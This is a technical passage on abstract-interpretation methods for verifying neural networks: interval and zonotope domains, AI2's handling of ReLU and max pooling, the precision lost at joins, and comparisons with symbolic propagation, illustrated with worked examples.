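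Twelve years later, Grundt and colleagues tested whether the staircase was useful. They trained 16 networks with 24 to 500 hidden neurons to advise a train on emergency braking, and posed four questions about each. One version of the formula used a staircase with p = 0.5. Another gave iSAT a direct rule for the sigmoid, which applies the function or its inverse to the ends of an interval. Their staircase was a little tighter than NeVer's because the height of each rectangle followed the curve, but 59% of the staircase runs hit the four-hour limit, against 44% of the runs with the direct rule. For one of the four questions, iSAT found proofs for two networks with the direct rule and none with the staircase. Grundt and colleagues suspect that the many cases in the staircase formula slow the solver down, but they had not yet checked this.

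### Repairing the network with spurious counterexamples

Pulina and Tacchella guessed that spurious counterexamples mark weak spots in the real network too, since a slightly less precise version of it might fail on those inputs. They also guessed that training on these counterexamples would help.

They first tried this by hand. They took the spurious counterexample from the first loop of the ±0.575 m check, for which the network predicted 0.484 m and the simulator gave a true position of 0.17 m. They added the input and its true position to the training set and trained a new network, which NeVer proved safe at ±0.4 m. For comparison, they trained ten other networks, each with one randomly chosen input added instead. The tightest bounds proved for these ranged from ±0.47 to ±0.6 m. A second round brought the repaired network to ±0.355 m, almost the target, while the networks with random additions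 reached between ±0.4 and ±0.56 m.

Some of the gain comes from retraining alone, since adding the best random input also improved on ±0.575 m. But in both rounds, adding the counterexample helped more than adding any of the ten random inputs, which is decent evidence for an experiment on a single arm. Pulina and Tacchella have no theoretical explanation, and they report that adding an example sometimes made a previously proved range unprovable.

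In practice there may be no simulator to supply the right answer, so the automated version labels each spurious counterexample with the network's own output and retrains inside the loop. These labels are useful because the network's output at a spurious counterexample lies within [l, h], so each new example pulls the retrained network towards an acceptable output at a weak spot.

This version proved ±0.450 m after three loops and 3.11 seconds, but failed at ±0.425 m. The proved range was still 28% wider than the target, down from 64% before repair. Keeping p at 0.5 and only retraining also proved ±0.450 m, but took 36 loops and 59 seconds. By then the added examples equaled about a quarter of the original training set, and Pulina and Tacchella warn of overfitting, where a network fits its training examples closely but does poorly on new ones. They report no comparison with random inputs for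 the automated version.

### Local safety and the solver comparisons

The blog post *Thoughts on “An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks”* (2016) objects to the safety property because anyone who needs the output to stay in a range can cut off values outside it. The post also points out that the arm's position follows from its joint angles by ordinary geometry, so nobody needs a network to compute it. Retraining in a loop is practical only because the network takes less than a second to train.

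Clipping the output would guarantee that it stays in range, but it wouldn't make the prediction right. At the counterexample above, clipping would change the network's output from 0.484 m to 0.35 m, still 0.18 m from the true position. The study's more useful result may be that a network with a small average error can be badly wrong on inputs that ordinary testing did not cover.

Pulina and Tacchella's later work partly meets the objection. *NeVer* (Tacchella, 2011) describes the tool, and Pulina and Tacchella (2012) compare SMT solvers, which are general-purpose constraint solvers for formulas that combine logic and arithmetic, on the formulas that such networks produce. The 2012 paper also introduced a property called local safety, which appears to require that an input close to a training example produce an output close to that example's output. Local robustness has the same structure,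 with a label in place of a number. The new case study used a network that predicts the forces and torques inside a robot arm from its joint positions and velocities, which are much harder to work out by hand than the outputs in the earlier case study.

Pulina and Tacchella found in 2011 that the formulas were hard for the SMT solvers of the time, which limited what the method could verify in practice. In 2018, Leofante and colleagues wrote that the networks in these early studies had tens of activation functions and that the encoding hardly scales to modern networks. Katz and colleagues, who introduced Reluplex, describe the earlier dedicated tools as limited to networks with a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 neurons.

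Solver-based interval methods have since handled larger networks, though slowly. Grundt and colleagues used iSAT with the direct sigmoid rule on two digit classifiers with 588 and 1,176 hidden neurons. Each pixel could change by up to 0.01, and for each image they checked separately whether each wrong digit could score at least as high as the right one. iSAT proved that it could not in 119 of 360 cases and reached the four-hour time limit in the other 241.

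Pulina and Tacchella's group has moved away from intervals. Its current tool is NeVer2, which Demarchi, Guidotti and colleagues (2024) present in *NeVer2* as a single program for designing, training and verifying networks. The slides *Abstraction-based methods for the Verification of Neural Networks with NeVer2*, by Guidotti, Demarchi and colleagues, keep the 2010 definition of a consistent abstraction but replace the intervals with star sets. A star set describes all the neurons in a layer as linear expressions in shared variables, so it keeps the relations between neurons that intervals discard.

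## Zonotopes and how they track correlations

Like a star set, a zonotope describes every neuron in a layer as a linear expression in shared variables. The hexagon in the running example is one:

x1 = 1 + 0.5e1 + 0.5e2,
x2 = 2 + 0.5e1 + 0.5e3.

A box would record only that x1 lies in [0, 2] and x2 in [1, 3], and would lose the connection through e1.

### Centre and generators

A zonotope for n neurons consists of a centre c, which is a list of n numbers, and a generator matrix G with one row for each neuron and one column for each noise symbol. With p symbols, it contains the points

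c + Ge for all e in [−1, 1]^p.

For the hexagon,

c = (1, 2) and G = ((0.5, 0.5, 0), (0.5, 0, 0.5)).

The shape consists of all the points that can be reached from the centre by moving along each column of G, forwards or backwards, by up to the column's full length. The hexagon's three pairs of parallel sides follow the directions of the columns (0.5, 0.5), (0.5, 0) and (0, 0.5).

A box is a zonotope in which each symbol appears in only one row, so a zonotope analysis can start from any box without losing precision. The brightened pictures of the 8 need 84 symbols, one for each pixel that can change. A single symbol can also appear in every row. For example, the images that FGSM produces for all ε between 0 and 0.3 lie on a line segment, because only the strength of the noise pattern changes. A zonotope with one column describes that segment exactly, whereas the smallest box around it also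 contains images whose pixels change by unrelated amounts.

### Affine layers lose nothing

Applying an affine layer to a point of the zonotope gives

W(c + Ge) + b = (Wc + b) + (WG)e.

The rule therefore replaces the centre c with Wc + b and the generator matrix G with WG. Each e gives a point in the old zonotope and that point's image in the new one. The new zonotope contains the image of every old point, so the rule is sound, and it contains no other points, so the rule is exact.

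In the running example, the weights (2, −1) and (0, 1) give, before ReLU,

output 1 = 2(1 + 0.5e1 + 0.5e2) − (2 + 0.5e1 + 0.5e3) = 0.5e1 + e2 − 0.5e3,
output 2 = 2 + 0.5e1 + 0.5e3.

The zonotope rule for affine layers, unlike the box rule, keeps the signs of the weights, so contributions from different paths can cancel. Applying several affine layers in a row gives the same result as applying their product, so the wrapping effect disappears.

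### Ranges and differences

Neuron i has the value c_i + g_i1e1 + … + g_ipep, where the g's are the entries of row i. Each term lies between −|g_ij| and |g_ij|. The symbols vary independently, so all the terms can reach their extremes at once, and the neuron's exact range over the zonotope is

c_i − (|g_i1| + … + |g_ip|) to c_i + (|g_i1| + … + |g_ip|).

The absolute coefficients for output 1 add up to 0.5 + 1 + 0.5 = 2, so its range is [−2, 2], compared with [−3, 3] for the box. Output 2 ranges over [1, 3].

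The same argument works for any weighted sum of neurons, as Goubault and Putot (2009), in *A Zonotopic Framework for Functional Abstractions*, prove. To compare two outputs i and k, subtract their expressions first and then bound the result. The exact minimum of the difference is

c_i − c_k − (|g_i1 − g_k1| + … + |g_ip − g_kp|).

In the example, output 2 minus output 1 before ReLU is 2 − e2 + e3, which has a minimum of 0. The two ranges alone would give a lower bound of only 1 − 2 = −1, even though both are exact. The zonotope gives a tighter bound because the shared symbol e1 cancels in the subtraction.

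An exercise in the lecture slides *Abstraction-based verification of neural networks* by Goubault and Putot shows the effect over two layers. The first input lies between 0.7 and 1.3, and the second between −0.3 and 0.3. The network applies the matrix ((1, 1), (1, −1)) twice, with ReLU in between. We want to prove that output 1 is always at least as large as output 2.

| | Zonotope expression | Zonotope range | Box |
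|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden neuron 1 | 1 + 0.3e1 + 0.3e2 | [0.4, 1.6] | [0.4, 1.6] |
| Hidden neuron 2 | 1 + 0.3e1 − 0.3e2 | [0.4, 1.6] | [0.4, 1.6] |
| Output 1 | 2 + 0.6e1 | [1.4, 2.6] | [0.8, 3.2] |
| Output 2 | 0.6e2 | [−0.6, 0.6] | [−1.2, 1.2] |
| Output 1 minus output 2 | 2 + 0.6e1 − 0.6e2 | [0.8, 3.2] | [−0.4, 4.4] |

Both hidden neurons stay positive, so ReLU doesn't change them, and the zonotope proves the property where the box fails. Gowal and colleagues' trick of subtracting the last layer's weights first would also make the box precise enough to prove it here.

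### Memory and time

A zonotope stores n(p + 1) numbers, while a box stores 2n. For a layer with n inputs and n outputs, computing WG takes n²p multiplications, compared with 2n² for the box.

The number of symbols also tends to grow, because in most current tools each unstable neuron adds a new one to cover the error that its ReLU introduces. *Abstract Interpretation of Fixpoint Iterators with Applications to Neural Networks* (Müller, Fischer and colleagues, 2023) gives the amount of computation for L layers of n neurons as on the order of L²n³ for zonotopes and Ln² for boxes. With 500 inputs, six layers of 500 neurons and every neuron unstable, that comes to about 2.6 billion multiplications for the zonotope and 3 million for the box. A modern graphics processor can do either in well under a second, but the gap grows quickly as the network gets wider.

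Checking a classifier's final zonotope takes only one subtraction and one sum for each competing label. Deciding whether one zonotope lies inside another is much harder. Feedforward networks never require this, but Müller and colleagues study networks that repeat one layer until its values settle, and analyzing these requires testing whether the zonotope has stopped growing. The exact test is co-NP-complete, so it probably has no fast algorithm, and Müller and colleagues consider even the approximate tests intractable beyond about 50 dimensions.

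### Sets that no zonotope matches

If c + Ge is in a zonotope, so is c − Ge, because reversing the sign of every symbol is allowed. Every zonotope is therefore symmetric about its centre, and any zonotope that encloses an asymmetric set also contains points outside that set.

Often there is no single best zonotope covering a set. For example, the triangle with corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1) becomes a parallelogram, which is a zonotope, if we add (1, 1), (1, −1) or (−1, 1) as a fourth corner. None of these three parallelograms contains a smaller zonotope that still covers the triangle. An analysis has to choose one, and the best choice depends on the later layers.

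ReLU often produces asymmetric sets. In the running example, the affine step turns the input region into a hexagon with corners (−1, 1), (1, 1), (2, 2), (1, 3), (−1, 3) and (−2, 2). ReLU leaves the part with a positive first coordinate unchanged and flattens the rest onto the vertical axis, so the exact output set is the pentagon with corners (0, 1), (1, 1), (2, 2), (1, 3) and (0, 3). Zonotopes are centrally symmetric, and a centrally symmetric polygon has an even number of corners, so no zonotope equals this pentagon.

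Unions also force a zonotope to include extra points. For inputs between −1 and 1, the graph of a neuron's value after ReLU against its input is two line segments that meet at 0. The smallest convex shape containing them is a triangle, and a zonotope has to add more points to that because it must be symmetric about its center.

In a network without max pooling, a zonotope analysis loses precision only at unstable ReLUs, whose inputs can be either positive or negative. If a neuron's input is never negative, the ReLU leaves its row unchanged, and if it is never positive, the ReLU sets the row and its centre to 0. AI2 handles unstable ReLUs by splitting the zonotope in two and joining the parts. Its successor, DeepZ, uses a single direct rule instead.

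### Polyhedra

Polyhedra, which Patrick Cousot and Nicolas Halbwachs introduced to program analysis in the late 1970s, do not have to be symmetric. Cutting a polyhedron is exact and adds one linear constraint to its description. The smallest polyhedron containing two others is always their convex hull. In the running example, polyhedra would reproduce the output pentagon exactly.

Full polyhedra are slow to compute with because the analysis needs two descriptions of the same shape. As the Goubault and Putot slides explain, a cut is easy to compute from a list of constraints, and a union is easy to compute from a list of corners. A ReLU requires both operations, and converting one list into the other can take exponential time. For example, the region for the brightened 8 has 84 free pixels, so it needs only 168 constraints but has 2^84 corners. Full polyhedra are therefore impractical for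 image classifiers. Later domains such as DeepPoly avoid this problem by allowing only a few linear constraints per neuron.

### From interval arithmetic to program analysis

The zonotope's linear expressions come from affine arithmetic, which Comba and Stolfi introduced in the 1990s as an alternative to interval arithmetic, according to *Quadratic Zonotopes* (2014). Affine arithmetic solves the simplest case of the dependency problem. For example, if x = 0.5 + 0.5e1, it computes x − x as exactly 0.

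Girard (2005), in *Reachability of Uncertain Linear Systems Using Zonotopes*, applied zonotopes to physical systems governed by a linear differential equation with an uncertain input. His algorithm, which JuliaReach's *A Reachability Algorithm* reproduces, divides time into short steps and computes a sequence of sets that together contain every possible trajectory. Zonotopes suit this well because the two operations it needs are exact. Moving a set forward in time means multiplying by a matrix, and adding an uncertain input means adding a second zonotope, which only requires adding the centres and writing the two generator matrices side by side.

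In 2009, Khalil Ghorbal, Goubault and Putot presented Taylor1+, a domain that brought zonotopes into abstract interpretation. It is part of Apron, the library of abstract domains that AI2 uses. Software has branches, so they had to handle cuts and unions of zonotopes, and analyzing ReLU in neural networks later required the same operations.

Goubault and Putot found that the smallest shape isn't always the most useful. In their example, a program takes x between −1 and 1, computes x + 1 if x is at least 0 and x − 1 otherwise, then subtracts x from the result. One zonotope represents the input as e1 and the result as e1 + e2, where e2 is a new symbol, so the subtraction gives e2, which lies in [−1, 1]. A second zonotope with half the area also encloses all pairs of input and result, but it uses only new symbols. Since e1 doesn't appear in the result, nothing cancels, and the subtraction gives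 [−3, 3].

For cuts, Ghorbal, Goubault and Putot (2010), in *A Logical Product Approach to Zonotope Intersection*, keep the linear expressions and put the condition on the noise symbols instead. Their test program takes x between 0 and 10, computes y = x² − x and branches on the sign of y. In noise symbols,

x = 5 + 5e1 and y = 32.5 + 45e1 + 12.5e2,

where e2 covers the error from replacing the square with a linear expression. If y is negative, then e1 can be at most about −0.44, since even e2 = −1 lowers y by only 12.5. The analysis shortens the interval of e1 accordingly, which limits x to about [0, 2.8]. The true limit is 1, so the cut is sound but loose. For the whole program, their method bounds the final y by [0, 9.72]. The exact range is [0, 3], and the standard domains they compared it with, polyhedra included, gave [0, 102] or worse. AI2 cuts its zonotopes in the same way, by shortening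 the intervals of noise symbols.

### Two uses from 2026

Researchers still build on this representation. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (Athavale, Teuber and colleagues, 2026) uses it to compare a network's behaviour on two inputs at once. The method checks that any two inputs within ε of each other get the same label, provided the network is confident in both answers. Without the confidence condition, no useful classifier could pass, because there are always two nearly identical inputs on opposite sides of a decision boundary.

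Their tool, TwoSafe, passes three zonotopes through the network, one for each input and one for the difference between them. For an input between 0 and 1 and ε = 0.1, it starts with

x = 0.5 + 0.45e1 + 0.05e2,
y = 0.5 + 0.45e1 + 0.05e3,
x − y = 0.05e2 − 0.05e3.

Because x and y share e1, they can range over the whole input interval while their difference stays within ±0.1. With entirely separate symbols, the difference could be as large as ±1. TwoSafe also updates the difference zonotope directly at each ReLU, because subtracting the other two zonotopes would count their separate errors twice.

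TwoSafe proved the property for ε = 0.001 on a network with 500 ReLU neurons that recognises physical activities from 561 sensor values. It took at most 13 seconds at each confidence threshold from 0.6 to 0.99. The earlier tool, which had been tested on no more than 15 ReLU neurons, ran out of memory. For ε = 0.01 and a threshold of 0.6, TwoSafe found a real counterexample. It was much slower on a deeper aircraft collision network with six layers of 50 neurons, taking 6,914 of the permitted 7,200 seconds at the lowest threshold. Athavale and colleagues also could not confirm that this network ever reaches that confidence within the region they checked, so the guarantee may not cover any inputs.

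In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) apply zonotopes to parts of language models using CORA, a reachability toolbox. Researchers often try to understand a language model by training a second, more readable network to imitate one of its layers. Ladner and Althoff bound how much the imitation can differ from the original layer over a box of internal values that covers several paraphrases of a sentence.

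For GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, the imitating network has 24,576 hidden neurons between layers of 768 values. Giving each hidden neuron a new symbol would produce a generator matrix with more than 600 million entries. Ladner and Althoff avoid building this matrix. They find each hidden neuron's range with interval bounds, which are exact for a single affine layer on a box, and then multiply the surrounding matrices together into one 768 × 768 matrix. Checking one layer for one sentence took a median of 1.4 minutes on a laptop.

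The certified deviations were fairly small in GPT-2's early layers, but the imitations became much less faithful in later layers. Attacks also found larger deviations in the later layers, so loose bounds can't fully explain the change. Retraining one imitation on its certified bounds reduced the bound by about 90%. Ladner and Althoff have not verified a whole language model, because the enclosures become too loose when they pass through many layers. They hope to certify each block separately and chain the results, but the input boxes they can handle are still about five times too small at the one GPT-2 layer for which they give a figure.

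## How AI2 handles ReLU and max-pooling layers

An affine layer turns one zonotope into another without losing precision. ReLU and max pooling are harder because they apply different formulas to different parts of the shape. AI2 splits the shape into one part for each case, applies that case's formula to the part, and encloses the results in a single shape.

For this procedure, Gehr and colleagues require an abstract domain to have an affine rule, a meet, a join, and an element ⊥ that represents the empty set. The meet (⊓) takes a shape and some linear conditions, and encloses the part of the shape that satisfies them. The join (⊔) encloses two shapes in one. Each operation must be sound but need not be precise. Boxes, zonotopes and polyhedra all offer these operations, so the same procedure can run with any of them.

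### Rewriting the layers

Gehr and colleagues first rewrite the whole network as a conditional affine transformation, or CAT function. There are three ways to build one:

- An affine function Wx + b is a CAT function.
- So is a case distinction, "case E1: f1(x), …, case Ek: fk(x)", if every fi is a CAT function. It returns fi(x) for the first condition Ei that x satisfies.
- So is any composition of CAT functions.

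A condition may compare two entries of x (xi ≥ xj) or compare one entry with zero (xi ≥ 0 or xi < 0), and it may join several comparisons with "and".

The ReLUs of a layer with n neurons become a chain of n case distinctions, one for each neuron:

ReLU_i(x) = case xi ≥ 0: x, case xi < 0: x with entry i set to 0.

Setting entry i to 0 is an affine operation, because it multiplies the vector by the identity matrix with row i replaced by zeros. A fully connected layer is therefore one affine function followed by ReLU_1, ReLU_2, ..., ReLU_n. The sigmoid isn't made of linear pieces, so it can't be described exactly in this way, and AI2 can't analyse the sigmoid networks that Pulina and Tacchella worked with.

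A convolutional layer needs only the right matrix. Take an image of 3 × 3 pixels, numbered x1 to x9 row by row, and a 2 × 2 filter with weights 1 and 0 in its top row, −1 and 2 in its bottom row, and a bias of 1. (The filter comes from an example by Gehr and colleagues, who slide it over a 4 × 4 image.) The filter fits into the image in four positions, and each position gives one row of the matrix:

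| Position | x1 | x2 | x3 | x4 | x5 | x6 | x7 | x8 | x9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Top right | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom left | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 2 | 0 |
| Bottom right | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 2 |

For an image with pixel rows (0, 4, 2), (−1, 0, 1) and (3, 1, 2), multiplying by this matrix and adding the bias gives 2, 7, −1 and 4, and ReLU then changes the −1 to 0. If a layer has several filters, each filter adds its own rows to the matrix.

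Max pooling takes more work. A 4 × 4 image has four 2 × 2 blocks, but when the pixels are in a single list, the values of a block are not next to each other. The first step is to multiply by a matrix that reorders the list so that they are. Then one case distinction handles each block. If x1 to x4 are now the values in the first block, it reads:

- case x1 ≥ x2 and x1 ≥ x3 and x1 ≥ x4: keep x1
- case x2 ≥ x1 and x2 ≥ x3 and x2 ≥ x4: keep x2
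- case x3 ≥ x1 and x3 ≥ x2 and x3 ≥ x4: keep x3
- case x4 ≥ x1 and x4 ≥ x2 and x4 ≥ x3: keep x4

"Keep x3" means multiplying by a matrix that moves x3 to the front, drops x1, x2 and x4, and copies the other 12 values. If the block holds 0, 1, 2 and −4, the third case applies and the output is 2. Processing each block shortens the list by three values, from 16 to 13, 10, 7 and finally 4.

### The case rule and its soundness

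AI2 needs a rule only for affine functions, which the domain supplies, and for case distinctions. For a function f with the cases E1 to Ek, the rule is

f#(a) = f1#(a ⊓ E1) ⊔ … ⊔ fk#(a ⊓ Ek).

Gehr and colleagues prove that the resulting analysis is sound: for every CAT function f and every shape a,

f(γ(a)) ⊆ γ(f#(a)).

To see why, take any point x in the shape a, and let Ei be the first condition it satisfies, so the network computes fi(x). The meet a ⊓ Ei contains every point of a that satisfies Ei, including x. Because the rule for fi is sound, the shape it produces from this meet contains fi(x), and so does the join. If two values in a pooling block are equal, x may satisfy several conditions and end up in several parts, but the join still contains fi(x). Compositions are sound because applying sound rules in sequence preserves soundness.

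With boxes, AI2's case rule gives the same bounds as ordinary interval arithmetic. If a neuron's input lies in [l, u] with l < 0 < u, AI2 splits the interval into [l, 0] and [0, u]. ReLU maps the first part to 0 and leaves the second unchanged, so their join is [0, u]. In a max-pooling block, each case assumes that one input is the largest and raises its lower bound to the largest lower bound in the block. The join of these cases also matches the interval result.

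When a neuron is stable, meaning its input is always positive or always negative in the shape, one of the two parts is empty (⊥), so the join leaves the other part unchanged. The precision at an unstable neuron depends on how the domain cuts the shape and joins the parts.

### ReLU on the running example

In the running example, the affine step gives the values before ReLU as

v1 = 0.5e1 + e2 − 0.5e3,
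v2 = 2 + 0.5e1 + 0.5e3.

Neuron 1 is unstable, with a range of [−2, 2], and AI2 handles it in three steps.

1. **Cut.** The part with v1 ≥ 0 keeps both expressions but restricts e2 to [0, 1]. The part with v1 < 0 restricts e2 to [−1, 0].
2. **Apply each case.** The positive part stays as it is. In the negative part v1 becomes 0, which leaves the vertical segment from (0, 1) to (0, 3).
3. **Join.** The segment already lies inside the positive part, so the positive part is the result.

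Neuron 2 is at least 1 everywhere, so its negative part is empty and its ReLU changes nothing. The final shape is

y1 = 0.5e1 + e2 − 0.5e3,
y2 = 2 + 0.5e1 + 0.5e3, with e2 in [0, 1] and e1 and e3 in [−1, 1].

This is still a zonotope. Writing e2 as 0.5 plus half of a symbol that ranges over [−1, 1] moves the centre to (0.5, 2).

The difference y2 − y1 is still 2 − e2 + e3, which is at least 0, so the property holds.

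### Why the cut is allowed

Gehr and colleagues state the new interval for e2 without deriving it, and it doesn't follow from the condition 0.5e1 + e2 − 0.5e3 ≥ 0 alone. The method they cite, from Ghorbal and colleagues, solves the condition for one symbol at a time, setting the others to the values that make it easiest to satisfy. With e1 = 1 and e3 = −1, e2 only has to be at least −1, which was already known. The method doesn't narrow the intervals for e1 or e3 either.

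Some points with v1 ≥ 0 come from a negative e2. For example, e1 = 1, e2 = −0.5 and e3 = −1 give v1 = 0.5 and v2 = 2, but so do e1 = 0, e2 = 0.5 and e3 = 0. The cut shape has to contain every point (v1, v2) with v1 ≥ 0, but the noise values that produce each point can change, because the next layer receives only v1 and v2.

We can check that no point is missing by fixing v2 and comparing the values of v1 that each shape allows. Let v2 = 2 + s, with s between −1 and 1. Then e1 + e3 = 2s, and 0.5e1 − 0.5e3 can be anything between −(1 − |s|) and 1 − |s|. Since v1 is this quantity plus e2, the slices are:

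| | Range of v1 when v2 = 2 + s |
|---|---|
| Original hexagon, e2 in [−1, 1] | −(2 − \|s\|) to 2 − \|s\| |
| Part of the hexagon with v1 ≥ 0 | 0 to 2 − \|s\| |
| AI2's cut, e2 in [0, 1] | −(1 − \|s\|) to 2 − \|s\| |

For every s, the last range contains the one above it, so the cut is sound. The negative side follows by symmetry.

The table also shows the points that the cut adds. At v2 = 2, AI2's shape extends to v1 = −1, while the exact positive part stops at 0. The extra points form a triangle with corners (0, 1), (0, 3) and (−1, 2), which increases the area from 3 to 4.

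### Checking the output

AI2 checks a property by intersecting the output shape with the property's negation. In the example, it computes the meet of the output shape with y2 < y1. The result is ⊥ (the empty set), so no output in the shape violates the property.

The general method that Gehr and colleagues describe can check any property that combines linear conditions with "and" and "or". It first rewrites the property in the form "(A or B) and (C or D) and …". A bracket fails only if all its conditions fail, so for each bracket the method takes the meet of the shape with the negations of those conditions and checks that the result is empty. For a digit classifier, local robustness is nine comparisons joined by "and", one for each wrong digit, so it takes nine meets. The requirement that label 3 never beats both label 1 and label 2 has the form "y1 ≥ y3 or y2 ≥ y3", so it takes one meet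 with two conditions, y1 < y3 and y2 < y3. The implementation supports only properties that join their conditions with "and".

For a zonotope, an analyzer can determine exactly whether the meet with one linear condition is empty, because it can compute the exact minimum of a linear expression over a zonotope. With two conditions, the meet may be empty even though the meet with each condition alone is not, and an approximate meet can miss this.

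The extra triangle doesn't affect the proof of y2 ≥ y1, since y2 − y1 is 3 at its tip, but it prevents other proofs. Gehr and colleagues point out that AI2 can't prove y1 ≥ 0 here, although a ReLU never outputs a negative number. In a deeper network, a neuron in the next layer that computed −y1 would never be positive, but from AI2's shape its range would appear to be [−2, 1]. The analysis would therefore treat it as unstable and lose precision on it as well.

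### When the cut removes nothing

The running example has three symbols for two neurons, which leaves some freedom in how to reach each point. When there is less freedom, shortening the intervals may not help at all. Take the diamond from the discussion of boxes, where two inputs between −1 and 1 give

s = e1 + e2 and t = e1 − e2.

The part with s ≥ 0 is a triangle with corners (0, −2), (0, 2) and (2, 0). The corner (0, −2) requires e1 = −1 and e2 = 1, and (0, 2) requires e1 = 1 and e2 = −1. Both symbols therefore keep their full intervals, and the cut returns the whole diamond, including the point where s = −2. A box, by contrast, would give s the range [0, 2] after ReLU.

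Ghorbal and colleagues encountered the same problem in their test program. In the branch where 32.5 + 45e1 + 12.5e2 ≥ 0, the condition gives no new bound on either symbol, although its negation considerably narrows the range of e1 in the other branch.

One partial remedy is to store an ordinary interval for each neuron alongside its linear expression and use whichever bound is tighter, as the analyser Fluctuat does. In the diamond, this would restore the bound s ≥ 0 after the ReLU. Another remedy is to store the cutting condition itself. In the running example, keeping 0.5e1 + e2 − 0.5e3 ≥ 0 as a constraint on the symbols would describe the positive part exactly. Ghorbal and colleagues allow for this in their theory, but bounding a neuron then requires solving two linear optimisation problems, and their implementation handled branches only with intervals. According to *Zonotopic Analysis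 of Quantization Error in Neural Networks* (2026), a 2024 paper by Lemesle and colleagues extended zonotopes with constraints of this type to verify neural networks.

### What the join loses

The running example would also succeed without the cut, since 2 − e2 + e3 would still be at least 0 if e2 kept its full interval. The proof depends much more on the join, which returns the positive part with its shared symbols intact because the segment happens to lie inside that part.

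Testing whether one zonotope contains another is impractical in a layer with hundreds of neurons, so the joins in the literature combine the two zonotopes one neuron at a time and cover whatever is left over with a new symbol for that neuron. *Perturbed affine arithmetic for invariant computation in numerical program analysis* (2008) gives a rule for two expressions whose ranges share an end point, as [0, 2] and the single value 0 do. For each noise symbol, the rule picks the number closest to zero in the interval between the two coefficients. If one of the expressions is the constant 0, every coefficient becomes 0. For example, joining 1 + 0.5e1 + 0.5e2 with 0 gives 1 + η, where η is a new symbol. The range [0, 2] is right, but the neuron is no longer connected to e1, e2, or the other neurons that depend on them.

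Unstable ReLUs lead to exactly this operation, because their negative part always becomes 0. The join that Ghorbal and colleagues describe would break the proof in the running example. Before it combines the two parts, it lets each symbol range over both of its intervals, so e2 goes back to [−1, 1] and the cut has achieved nothing. It then replaces neuron 1's expression with a single new symbol:

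y1 = 2η, y2 = 2 + 0.5e1 + 0.5e3.

The lower bound on y2 − y1 drops from 0 to 1 − 2 = −1, so AI2 would fail to verify a true property. Keeping the two parts as separate zonotopes postpones the join and avoids this loss of precision, but AI2 then has more shapes to process.

### Symbolic propagation as a comparison

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Deep Neural Networks with Symbolic Propagation*, measured how much precision the join loses. Their method keeps a linear expression for every stable neuron. For an unstable neuron, it introduces a new symbol that ranges from 0 to the neuron's upper bound.

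In one example, the inputs are x between 4 and 6 and y between 4.5 and 5. Hidden neuron 1 computes 2x + 3y, which is always positive, so ReLU leaves it unchanged. Hidden neuron 2 computes x − y, which lies in [−1, 1.5]. Because this value can be negative or positive, the neuron is unstable, and the method replaces its ReLU output with a new symbol r in [0, 1.5]. The network's output is then 2x + 3y − r, which the method bounds within [20, 27]. The true range is [21.5, 26]. The bounds are loose because the method treats r as independent of x and y.

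Yang and colleagues argue that this method, even when it uses only boxes, is more precise than a plain zonotope analysis of a fully connected network on a box region. Both methods are exact for affine layers and stable neurons, so their precision differs only at unstable neurons. They write that the zonotope's join at these neurons "destroys all the relations among them". Their method's new symbol drops the same relations but never goes below 0.

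The argument holds for joins that work one neuron at a time, but not for every zonotope analysis. If we treat e1, e2 and e3 in the running example as the network's inputs, the region is a box. Symbolic propagation then gives y1 its own symbol in [0, 2], and the lower bound on y2 − y1 is −1. The shape that Gehr and colleagues draw for the same network gives a lower bound of 0. A join that keeps some shared symbols can therefore give a tighter bound than introducing a new symbol.

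In practice, though, symbolic propagation did much better. The table gives the bounds Yang and colleagues computed for one output of several MNIST classifiers. They used a single image and let each pixel with an intensity of at least 0.4 brighten independently.

| Network | Boxes | Zonotopes | Boxes with symbols | Zonotopes with symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 layers of 20 | [−24.6, 17.8] | [−13.1, 5.5] | [−6.8, −0.5] | [−6.8, −0.5] |
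| 3 layers of 100 | [−46.2, 47.3] | [−28.1, 24.0] | [−10.6, 1.8] | [−10.6, 1.8] |
| 9 layers of 200 | [−206,814, 231,106] | [−189,630, 211,903] | [−70,992, 79,330] | [−70,992, 79,330] |
| Convolutional | [−527, 463] | [−206, 167] | [−254, 213] | [−95, 65] |

None of the bounds for the nine-layer network are useful, because an error in one layer makes more neurons unstable in the next. The methods differed more on a smaller region, where only pixels of at least 0.9 could brighten. Boxes identified 469 of that network's 1,800 neurons as stable, zonotopes 770, and symbolic propagation 1,773. This suggests that almost all the neurons the zonotope analysis treated as unstable were in fact stable, and became uncertain only because of precision lost in earlier layers. For the larger region, even symbolic propagation identified only 263 neurons as stable.

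### One neuron at a time

AI2 applies a layer's ReLUs one at a time, so for every unstable neuron it cuts the whole layer's shape and then joins the results. Each join may enlarge the shape before AI2 processes the next neuron, and may also remove relations that the next cut could have used.

For example, |s| + |t| can't exceed 2 in the diamond, so s must be 0 whenever t is 2, and the two ReLU outputs sum to at most 2. If the first join gives s its own new symbol, the analysis can no longer use this connection when it handles t. It can then conclude only that each output lies in [0, 2], so a neuron in the next layer that adds them appears to reach 4.

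In *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification* (2018), Singh, Gehr and colleagues call AI2's ReLU rule generic, slow and imprecise, and attribute this partly to the join, which takes a lot of computation. Their replacement, DeepZ, skips the cut and join and changes only the expression of the neuron being processed. Gehr and Martin Vechev worked on both systems. Albarghouthi explains DeepZ's advantage geometrically. For an unstable ReLU, a plain interval encloses the input and output in a rectangle, but a zonotope can use a parallelogram, which fits the ReLU's graph more closely and keeps part of the relationship between input and output.

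### Max pooling on zonotopes

For pooling, a cut can use relations that a box doesn't have. Yang and colleagues give an example with two values,

x1 = 2 + e1 + e2 and x2 = 2 + e1 − e2,

each of which ranges over [0, 4]. The condition x1 ≥ x2 reduces to e2 ≥ 0, because e1 cancels. In that case the maximum is 2 + e1 + e2 with e2 in [0, 1], which lies in [1, 4]. By symmetry, the other case gives the same range, so the join is [1, 4]. This is exact, whereas the box rule gives [0, 4].

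The last row of the table above reflects this advantage. The convolutional network is the only one with max pooling and the only one for which zonotopes with symbols beat boxes with symbols. Even plain zonotopes gave tighter bounds on this network than boxes with symbols.

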